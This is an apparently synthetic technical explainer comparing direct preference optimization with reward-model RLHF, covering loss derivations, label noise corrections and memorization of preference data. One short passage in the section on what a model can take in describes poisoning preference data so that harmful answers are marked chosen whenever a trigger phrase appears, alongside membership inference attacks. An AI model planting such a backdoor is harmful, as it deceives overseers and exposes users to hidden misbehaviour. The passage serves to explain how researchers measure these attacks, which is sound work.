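# Direct preference optimization and reward-model reinforcement learning: what each takes in from preference data

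## Two ways to train a model on human comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and reward-model reinforcement learning are two methods for training a language model on human judgments about which of two answers is better. Both come after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has learned to respond to requests through supervised fine-tuning on good example answers. Preference training then shifts the model's behavior toward answers that people like, including in qualities such as tone and helpfulness, for which no single correct example exists.

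Reward-model reinforcement learning is the older method, and is what most people mean by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers first fit a separate scoring model to the comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which skips the scoring model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons.

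The two methods have the same objective in theory, but the same data can affect the finished model differently depending on which one is used. Following a single comparison through each method shows where the difference could come from.

### One comparison

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One answer, from Google's Flan-T5-XXL, is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The person comparing the answers preferred GPT-4's.

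This whole record, consisting of the prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected answer $y_l$ (for "loser"), is called a comparison or preference pair. It doesn't include the reason for the choice. GPT-4's answer is correct, but it is also longer, more cautious and more polite, and it presents the name as correct only as of the model's last update. Any of these traits could explain the label, and a training method could teach a model any of them, or just the exact words.

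The model under training is the policy, written $\pi$. It is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and it builds each answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

### Hidden scores

Both methods usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores:

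$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer's chance is 73% when the scores differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2 and 95% when they differ by 3. The score difference is the log-odds that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the scores themselves.

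This assumption requires more than a consistent ranking of answers. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that preferences fit the model if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around any three answers. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Each score difference is then 1, so A's score must exceed C's by 2, which means people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer A only 73% of the time, their ranking is still consistent, but no set of scores reproduces their choices. A bigger network doesn't help, because it still gives each answer a single score. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, add that the assumption is unreasonable for labels pooled from many people, which is how large datasets are made. DPO and the usual reward model both have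 this weakness, so it doesn't by itself distinguish them.

### Training through a reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next token and put in a layer that outputs one number. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. On the South African pair the loss is 0.69 while the two scores are equal, and it falls toward zero as the Ramaphosa answer pulls ahead. Liu and colleagues point out that with a linear final layer this is ordinary logistic regression. The network turns each answer into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters), and the final layer puts weights on the difference between the two lists. The finished reward model can score any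 answer, including answers that no labeler has ever read.

In the second stage the policy generates its own answers to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward odd answers that the reward model overrates, or collapse onto one high-scoring answer. The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO),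 which limits the size of each update.

### Training without one

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. A line of algebra turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy. The first is never above zero, and it equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy: the reference model, with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

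Suppose the two answers about South Africa are the only possible ones, the reference model gives the Ramaphosa answer a 20% probability, and that answer's reward is 1 higher than the other's. The best policy then gives the Ramaphosa answer a probability of 40% with $\beta=1$, 65% with $\beta=0.5$, and above 99.9% with $\beta=0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, since it sums over every possible answer. The trick in DPO is to avoid needing it. Solving the formula for the reward gives

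$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ term cancels. What remains is a formula for the labels in terms of the policy alone, and training can fit the policy to the comparisons directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

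This is the reward-model loss with the separate model's score replaced by the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The margin is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. Other direct methods change the shape of the loss. For example, identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss with a fixed target margin, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes.

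### When the two routes meet

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution costs nothing in expressive power. Every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, equals the implicit reward of some policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove the corresponding result about outcomes: under ideal conditions both methods arrive at the best policy for the true reward. Taken together, the conditions are these:

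- The reference model gives every possible answer some probability, and $\beta$ is above zero.
- Both methods use the same reference model, the same $\beta$ and the same distribution of prompts.
- The reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy can represent the best policy for that reward.
- People choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the supply of comparisons is unlimited.
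- Each optimization reaches its exact optimum.

Swamy and colleagues show that the two methods produce the same policy from any set of comparisons, however small, if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, the policy class contains the best-fitting policy, and the optimization is exact. These conditions are weaker than those needed for the policy to be correct, so both methods can produce the same wrong policy.

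Real training runs do not meet these conditions. InstructGPT, for instance, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. When one of the two models cannot represent its target, either method can outperform the other.

There is reason to doubt the further condition for equivalence that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, that the reference model must not lean too strongly against the chosen answers. The reference model in the worked example above does lean that way, and with $\beta=1$ the Ramaphosa answer doubles its probability to 40% but remains the less likely of the two. That 40% is the optimum of both the reinforcement learning objective and DPO, as the paper's own formula for the best policy also implies. The condition therefore determines whether the shared optimum favors the answer that people preferred,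 not whether the two methods share an optimum. Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's shrinking gradients can leave a policy stuck favoring the rejected answer, which is a separate claim about optimization in practice.

### Where the data enters

The more telling contrast is in the updates. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta(\ell_w-\ell_l)\big]$$

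where $m$ is the margin, and $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and the rejected answer.

DPO computes each log-probability as a sum over tokens, so an update on the South African pair acts on the tokens of Ramaphosa's name, every token of the advice to check recent sources, and, with the opposite sign, the tokens of Zuma's name. A factor in front scales the update. It starts at 0.5 because the policy and the reference model are identical at first. It drops to about 0.05 once the margin reaches 3 and rises to 0.95 if the margin is −3, where the policy strongly contradicts the label. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this factor, which only raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones, their summarization model produced long strings of the word "when".

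The DPO loss constrains only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so both answers can become less likely even as the loss falls, a point Wills and colleagues stress. For example, if the chosen answer falls to half its old probability and the rejected one to a tenth, the ratio improves fivefold, and the lost probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the data.

For reinforcement learning the gradient, in its plainest form and without PPO's refinements, is

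$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\Big(r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $y$ is an answer that the policy has just generated, perhaps one short sentence naming Ramaphosa. The formula does not include GPT-4's wording. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* that this stage uses only the prompts from its training examples, not the accompanying answers. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) use the same fact in *Exposing Privacy Gaps* to argue that DPO exposes more of its training data. The labeled answers are used to train the reward model, whose gradient has the same kind of weighting as DPO's. They then affect the policy through the reward model's score, which is one number per generated answer.

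The reward model's score conveys little of the labeled text to the policy, but it can convey some. A reward model that had fitted GPT-4's disclaimer very closely might score near copies of it highly, and a policy that happened to generate one would then become more likely to do so again. Labeled text can also reach the policy before preference training begins. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues had no fine-tuned model to start from, so they made a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen answers. A policy that starts from such a model has already been trained on those answers.

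Using a reward model cannot add information about what people want beyond what the comparisons already contain. Swamy and colleagues base this on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which processing data can lose information about its source but never create any. The policy's own answers add no new human judgments either, since the reward model that scores them learned from the same comparisons. The reward model therefore acts as a filter, and experiments are needed to determine whether it mostly removes exact wording and labeling mistakes or the preference itself.

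### Three differences in one

Switching from DPO to PPO changes at least three things at once. PPO uses a separate reward model. It trains on on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current policy, while standard DPO uses a fixed set collected earlier. PPO can also train on prompts whose answers nobody has compared. In the summarization experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, PPO used unlabeled Reddit posts that DPO did not.

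The switch to on-policy answers also changes which answers the KL penalty covers. PPO penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model on the answers it currently generates. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that the penalty in DPO is only implicit, holding at the ideal solution but not actively constraining the policy during training. DPO has no term that measures drift on answers outside the dataset.

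Feng and colleagues analyze the on-policy difference by bounding how far each method can fall short of the best policy, leaving out the KL penalty for simplicity. Both bounds include error from estimating the reward and from having a limited sample of prompts. DPO's bound also includes error from having only a few sampled answers per prompt. Reward-model reinforcement learning avoids this term because the reward model can score as many new answers as the developer chooses to generate. The bounds are upper limits, so this extra error is possible for DPO but may not occur.

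General verdicts on the two methods need care because the methods differ in several ways at once. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) rate classic RLHF as strong on unfamiliar inputs and DPO as weak, and describe DPO as highly sensitive to noisy labels. They attribute much of this to RLHF's separate reward model. Comparing the two methods directly cannot support that attribution, because RLHF's on-policy answers or extra prompts could also explain the results. Hybrid methods make it possible to vary one factor at a time. In online DPO, for example, a reward model ranks the policy's own answers, and the DPO loss then trains on the best and worst of them.

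### What a model can take in

"Absorbing" preference data can mean several things, and each has its own test.

The most literal thing a model can take in from preference data is text that it later reproduces. Pappu and colleagues prompt a trained model with the first part of a training example and compare its most likely continuation with the original. They divide the number of edits that separate the two texts by the length of the longer one, and count a result of 0.1 or less as a match. A match alone proves little, since any decent model might give the same answer, such as the name Ramaphosa. So they also require that a control model, which never trained on the example, fails to produce the same text, a criterion called counterfactual memorization. Strictly, this requires a new control model for every example, but they use one for all of them to save computation.

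A model can reveal what was in its training data without reproducing it. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a text tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. The attacker computes a score from the model, such as how much more probable the text is under that model than under the reference model, and guesses that the text was in the training set if the score passes a threshold. Feng and colleagues distinguish attacks on a prompt with one answer from attacks on a prompt with both answers, which also reveal that someone compared the two answers.

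Preference labels can also be noisy. If the PRISM user had clicked on Jacob Zuma by accident, a method that fits every label closely would have learned the mistake. To measure this effect, experimenters reverse a known share of the labels, then check whether the trained model ranks those pairs the wrong way round and how much its accuracy drops on clean comparisons held out of training.

Labeler bias differs from noise because it consistently favors one kind of answer. If people tend to pick the longer answer, the trained model may write even longer answers than the ones they chose. Researchers measure the length of the model's answers, or their agreement with the user's stated opinions, before and after training. They then compare the change with the bias already in the labels.

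Developers want the preference to transfer to new prompts and to answers from other sources. A reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons is easy to compute. For a policy trained with DPO, there are two such accuracies, and they can differ. The first is how often the policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The second, which Wills and colleagues call contextual preference accuracy, is how often the policy has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the reference model. The policy that moved the Ramaphosa answer from 20% to 40% is correct by the second measure but not the first. Neither measures the quality of the answers a policy generates, so many studies also have people or another model judge newly generated answers side by side.

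Finally, an attacker may poison the data by planting or altering comparisons so that the trained model misbehaves. For instance, the attacker might mark harmful answers as chosen whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. Researchers measure how often the planted behavior appears with and without the phrase, and what share of the dataset the attacker has to control.

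## Unanimous and mistaken labels

When only one person compares two answers, the label is unanimous, however much people in general would disagree. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the Ramaphosa answer in the South African example. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference should then be $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$. But a single label records 100% support for one answer, and one time in five that is the answer naming Zuma. A few more labels don't solve the problem, because three labelers would still all pick the Ramaphosa answer 51% of the time.

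### A margin with no limit

The DPO loss on one pair, $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for a margin of $m$, is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.00005 at 10. It keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce a 100% preference only with an infinite difference in reward. The formula for the best policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty.

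The KL penalty can't prevent this because it is bounded. If the reference model gives an answer a 20% probability, a policy that always produces that answer has a KL divergence of $\log 5$, or about 1.61. The penalty is therefore $1.61\beta$, and an unlimited reward difference outweighs that at any $\beta$.

$\beta$ changes how far the policy must move from the reference model to reach a given margin. The margin equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio gap, which is how much the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have changed relative to the reference model. When $\beta=1$, a margin of 3 requires a gap of 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. When $\beta=0.1$, the same margin requires a gap of 30, which multiplies the odds by about ten trillion.

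Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found the same behavior in a small simulation with three possible answers and three labels, in which A was preferred to B, B to C, and A to C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A at every penalty strength they tried. Real training runs are much shorter relative to the data, so a finished model does not reach the infinite margin that the loss favors.

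### Why a reward model might stop sooner

A reward model trained on the same pair has the same problem, because its loss is the same function of the score difference. Without regularization, that difference also grows without limit. Reinforcement learning against an infinite difference would reduce the rejected answer's probability to zero, just as DPO does.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept this, but argue that reward models are safer in practice because they underfit. Developers regularize them, which keeps the scores finite and smaller than an exact fit to the unanimous labels would require. Because the reward is finite, the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. They argue that DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model.

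This argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose reward-model training stops at a score difference of 3, and reinforcement learning then reaches its optimum with $\beta=0.1$. The odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one rise by a factor of $e^{3/0.1}$, or about ten trillion. DPO training that stops at a margin of 3 with the same $\beta$ raises the odds by the same factor. Any protection must therefore come from reward-model training stopping at smaller differences than DPO does, or from reinforcement learning stopping short of its optimum.

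Both are plausible, but they are training practices that can also be used with DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a remedy for DPO. They cite earlier work on regularizing reward models but did not test one experimentally, so the claim that underfitting protects the policy is a hypothesis in their paper.

### A third answer that nobody compared

Because DPO constrains only a ratio, the probability of a third answer stays open. Suppose the reference model gives 40% to the Ramaphosa answer, 40% to the Zuma answer and 20% to an answer naming Thabo Mbeki, an earlier president, which no labeler has compared with anything. Here are two policies that training might produce:

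| | Ramaphosa | Zuma | Mbeki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Policy 1 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Policy 2 | 9% | 1% | 90% |

Before rounding, both policies make the Ramaphosa answer nine times as likely as the Zuma answer. They therefore have the same DPO loss at any $\beta$, even though Policy 2 nearly always gives an answer that nobody has endorsed.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use a more extreme version. Their reference model gives the chosen and rejected answers a probability of 50% each and a third answer zero. A policy that gives the third answer 90%, the chosen answer 10% and the rejected answer zero minimizes the DPO loss. Reinforcement learning can't produce that policy, because the KL penalty for using an answer that the reference model never gives is infinite. They conclude that every policy PPO can find is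 also a DPO solution, but that PPO can't find every DPO solution.

That example depends heavily on the zero probability. A language model gives practically every answer some probability. If it gives Mbeki 20%, reinforcement learning can reach Policy 2 too. With $\beta=1$, this happens when the reward model scores the Mbeki answer 3.0 above the Ramaphosa answer. No label rules out that gap, because the reward model learned from the same single comparison.

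So under either method, what happens to the third answer depends on how training generalizes, because the data doesn't determine it. If every answer had its own parameter, DPO would raise the Ramaphosa answer's parameter, lower the Zuma answer's by the same amount and leave the Mbeki answer's unchanged. At a ratio of nine, that gives Policy 1. Training a reward model with a separate score for each answer, then running reinforcement learning with $\beta=1$, also gives Policy 1. In a real network the answers share parameters, so an update on one pair can also raise or lower other answers.

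Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, using eight prompts and eight possible answers to each. The preference data covered only some of the prompt-answer pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 11% to 23%. The reward model made similar mistakes, overrating some uncovered answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low in this simulation because of the explicit KL penalty on the answers it generated.

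### When the label is wrong

If the labeler clicked on the Zuma answer by accident, DPO will still push the margin toward Zuma without limit. Other comparisons may teach the policy to prefer correct answers, but the mistaken pair then gets more weight, in both DPO and reward-model training. Researchers have proposed several changes to the loss, and three of them show the main options.

**Identity preference optimization (IPO).** Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. A probability can't exceed 1, so the reward stays bounded. With two equally likely answers and a unanimous label, the chosen answer beats a random draw 75% of the time, counting a draw against itself as a half, and the rejected answer does so 25% of the time. The difference is one half. Dividing it by the penalty strength, which they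 call $\tau$ and which plays the part of $\beta$, gives the target for the log-ratio gap $h$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

The target gap is 0.5 when $\tau=1$ and 5 when $\tau=0.1$. If the two answers start out equally likely, the chosen one ends at 62% in the first case and 99.3% in the second. So the penalty strength again controls how far the policy moves, even though the label is unanimous. However, IPO doesn't determine what happens to a third answer that never appears in the comparisons. An appendix to the same paper shows that infinitely many policies minimize the loss in that case.

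**Label smoothing, or conservative DPO (cDPO).** Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed this in 2023. It assumes that each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and mixes the loss for the label with the loss for its reverse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The minimum is at $m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, where the policy's implied confidence in the label is $1-\varepsilon$. This margin is 2.20 for an error rate of 10% and 0.41 for 40%. If the margin goes past this value, the gradient changes sign and brings it back.

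**Robust DPO (rDPO).** Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon=0.4$, this is three times the loss for the recorded label minus twice the loss for its reverse. If the same pair is labeled many times, with 40% of the labels flipped, the average is $0.6(3L-2L')+0.4(3L'-2L)=L$, where $L$ is the loss for the correct label and $L'$ the loss for the wrong one. Clean data would give the same loss.

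The effects of flipped labels cancel in the rDPO loss only on average. On a single pair, the rDPO loss falls toward minus infinity as the margin grows, whereas the DPO loss flattens out near zero. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the factor scaling each rDPO update is DPO's factor plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. At a margin of 3 and $\varepsilon=0.4$, DPO's factor is 0.05 and rDPO's is 2.05. A network flexible enough to treat every pair separately would therefore drive up all the margins, including those for flipped labels.

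The table below compares the losses on the South African pair, with $\beta=\tau=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The second and third columns are for a single label. The last column is for a very large number of labels from a population in which 80% prefer the Ramaphosa answer, with 10% of the labels flipped at random.

| Loss | Target margin, one label | Change in the odds, one label | Target margin, many labels |
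|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | Unlimited | 1.05 |
| IPO | 0.50 | 148-fold | 0.24 |
| cDPO | 2.20 | 3.5-billion-fold | 0.81 |
| rDPO | None | Unlimited | 1.39 |

With one label, IPO and cDPO limit the damage from a mistake but can't detect it. They move the policy toward Zuma as far as they would have moved it toward Ramaphosa. cDPO's limit is also very loose when $\beta$ is small.

With many labels, only rDPO recovers the 1.39 that matches the population's real preference. cDPO ends up further from it than plain DPO, because it smooths labels whose split the flips have already brought closer to even. IPO estimates a different quantity, which would be 0.30 without the flips.

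Plain DPO still favors the right answer in the last column. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) gives the general rule that DPO's ideal margin is the log-odds of the labels as recorded. Flipping 10% of the labels reduces support for the Ramaphosa answer from 80% to 74% and shrinks the margin to 1.05. Flipping 40% reduces support to 56% and the margin to 0.24. The margin changes sign only if more than half of the labels flip.

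### Averaging over different pairs

When a dataset has one label per pair, labels can be averaged only across similar pairs. If many other comparisons favor correct and up-to-date answers, a model may learn to prefer such answers and rank the mislabeled pair correctly despite its label. Whether this happens depends on the data, the model and the length of training.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyze a simple case for DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related direct method. Their prompts form two clusters in the model's internal representation, and the correct answer is a single token that depends on the cluster. Random flips then reverse a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels. They prove that the error rate on new prompts stays near zero as long as

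$$\varepsilon\le\frac12-\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\gamma$ measures how tightly the clusters concentrate. The clusters must also lie far enough apart. With enough well-separated data, then, training can tolerate flip rates close to 50%. With spread-out or overlapping clusters it needs far more comparisons to reach the same accuracy. At exactly 50% the labels contain no information, and the expected error rate is 50% too.

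This is consistent with the result about unlimited margins because the two concern different stages of training. The theorem covers only a limited number of steps, before the loss has fallen very far. At that stage, the correct labels in a cluster all push the model in the same direction, and the model hasn't trained long enough to fit individual flipped labels.

Im and Li also trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's collections of statements that express or reject a given trait, such as a willingness to make acausal trades. As the flip rate rose, accuracy fell at different rates on different collections, in line with how well separated the data was. These tasks are much cleaner than ordinary preference data, in which a prompt can have many good answers, each hundreds of tokens long. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of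 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Robust DPO relies on averaging of the same kind. For policies with $d$ adjustable weights on fixed features, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that its error in estimating the weights is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. To guarantee the same accuracy as DPO on clean labels, it needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data. That is 1.6 times as much for a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as much for 40%. The bound is useful when $n$ is much larger than $d$, which is the opposite of a network that can fit every pair separately.

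The method also requires the flip rate, which developers rarely know. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it on held-out data. Developers know the exact rate in one case, when labelers flip their own answers at random to protect their privacy. Under local differential privacy, a common standard, each labeler would reverse 27% of their labels if the privacy parameter were set to 1. Correcting for that takes 4.7 times as much data.

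### Does a reward model smooth out the noise?

Xiao and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model protects reinforcement learning from bad labels. If so, the reward model must learn more accurate preferences than DPO does from the same labels.

Theory gives no reason to expect that. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) study both methods with linear models, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the policy's log-probabilities have the same form. For both methods, learning from the comparisons becomes logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Wrong labels enter both regressions in the same way, and the bounds on the estimation error have the same form. If labels are flipped at random at a known rate, the resulting error shrinks to zero at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the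 number of comparisons $n$ grows. If someone can choose which labels to corrupt, some error may remain however much data there is.

Zhou and colleagues' guarantee for reinforcement learning requires the comparisons to cover the kinds of answers that a good policy would give, while their guarantee for DPO has the much stronger requirement of coverage for every policy that training could produce. The advantage comes from a form of reinforcement learning that maximizes the worst-case reward across all reward functions compatible with the data, which ordinary PPO doesn't do. A separate reward model makes this approach possible, but it doesn't remove noise from the labels.

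Ray Chowdhury and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that compare DPO and PPO on the same flipped labels. They trained GPT-2 large, a small model even in 2024, to complete the openings of movie reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, on a scale where 1 is best. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, flipped each label with a probability of 40%, and trained on 10,000 of these pairs.

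The DPO runs and the reward models each trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data. PPO then ran for one pass over the training prompts. On clean labels both methods reached an average reward of 0.99. With the flipped labels they reached the following:

| | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

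With the ordinary loss, PPO's reward fell by 0.21 and DPO's by 0.11. This is the opposite of what the smoothing claim predicts, but it doesn't establish that DPO is more robust. DPO's reward went from 0.93 after 200 steps to 0.72 after 400, which was below PPO's final result, and then back up to 0.88 after 600. The experiment also can't separate errors in the reward model from poor tuning of the PPO stage.

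The comparison within the PPO row is more informative. Changing only the reward model's loss raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.94. If the ordinary reward model had averaged out the flipped labels, the correction would have made little difference. So reward models are vulnerable to label noise too, at least when 40% of the labels are wrong and training makes only one or two passes over the data.

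IPO scored 0.82 in the same experiment, lower than DPO. Limiting the margin prevents extreme overfitting but doesn't recover information hidden by the flipped labels. Label smoothing helped the reward model and hurt DPO, which suggests that its effect depends on the rest of the training setup.

Nobody knows the true error rate in Anthropic's real dialogue data, but Ray Chowdhury and colleagues got the best results by assuming it was 10%. They measured how often a judge model preferred the policy's answer to the chosen answer in the data. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved this win rate over the fine-tuned starting model by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%. They didn't include PPO in this test.

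### Correcting individual labels

A single flip rate for the whole dataset describes human error only crudely, because people make more mistakes on close or difficult comparisons, and for some pairs neither answer is better. Two methods from 2026 therefore try to assess each label separately. Both papers compare their method with other direct methods and not with PPO, so their results don't show whether a reward model helps.

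Qu and colleagues train a small additional network to weight each pair using the two answers' implicit rewards. Because they have no clean labels to train it on, they translate each prompt from English to Chinese and back, and adjust the weights so that the policy's preference between the two answers stays the same for both wordings. On summarization and Anthropic's dialogue data, the method improved on several versions of DPO, with larger gains at medium and high rates of random label flips. But a consistent preference can still be wrong, since a policy that had learned to prefer the Zuma answer could prefer it under both wordings.

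*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts labels into correct, flipped and tied. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, the method compares each pair's margin with the recent average. It treats a high margin as evidence that the label is correct, a low margin as evidence that it is flipped, and a margin near the average as evidence of a tie. The loss then keeps the label, reverses it or pushes the margin toward zero, in proportion to the evidence.

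Cho and colleagues compared this method with plain DPO in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The method's answers won 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. The size of the gain depends partly on the judge. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method won 61% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 in the main results, but 57% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

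Their main results also include a test of label smoothing on real preference data, with three models and seven benchmarks. cDPO performed worse than plain DPO in 18 of the 21 combinations. This agrees with the dialogue results from 2024 and suggests that treating every label as equally doubtful often does more harm than good.

PLC-DPO can correct a label only while the policy's margin still contradicts it. If the policy has already fitted the mistaken Zuma label, the pair has a high margin and the method treats the label as correct. Cho and colleagues checked for this kind of self-confirmation and report that the sorting remained stable. But they trained for only one pass through the data, which gives a policy little chance to memorize a mistaken label before the correction begins.

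## Repeating training examples word for word

A policy can fit a mistaken label without being able to recite either answer. To fit the label, training only has to shift the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, whereas reciting an answer requires nearly every token in it to become the model's most likely next token. The difference matters for privacy because companies often collect comparisons from their users' conversations and code.

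In the main experiment on this question, from 2024, Pappu and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind followed a set of synthetic programs through each stage of reward-model reinforcement learning and, separately, through IPO, the direct method with a fixed target margin. Their models fill in gaps in code, given the text before and after each gap.

### What counts as memorized

In this setting, the target $x_t$ is the text that belongs in the gap, and the prompt $x_p$ is the code around it. A model $f_1$ has counterfactually memorized the target, judged against a control model $f_2$, if

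$$d\big(f_1(x_p),\,x_t\big)\le 0.1\quad\text{and}\quad d\big(f_2(x_p),\,x_t\big)>0.1$$

where $d$ is the edit distance as a fraction of the longer text, and $f(x_p)$ is what a model writes when it always picks the most likely next token. For a line of 50 characters, the threshold allows five edits. The second condition rules out easy guesses, such as the closing parenthesis after `range(10`.

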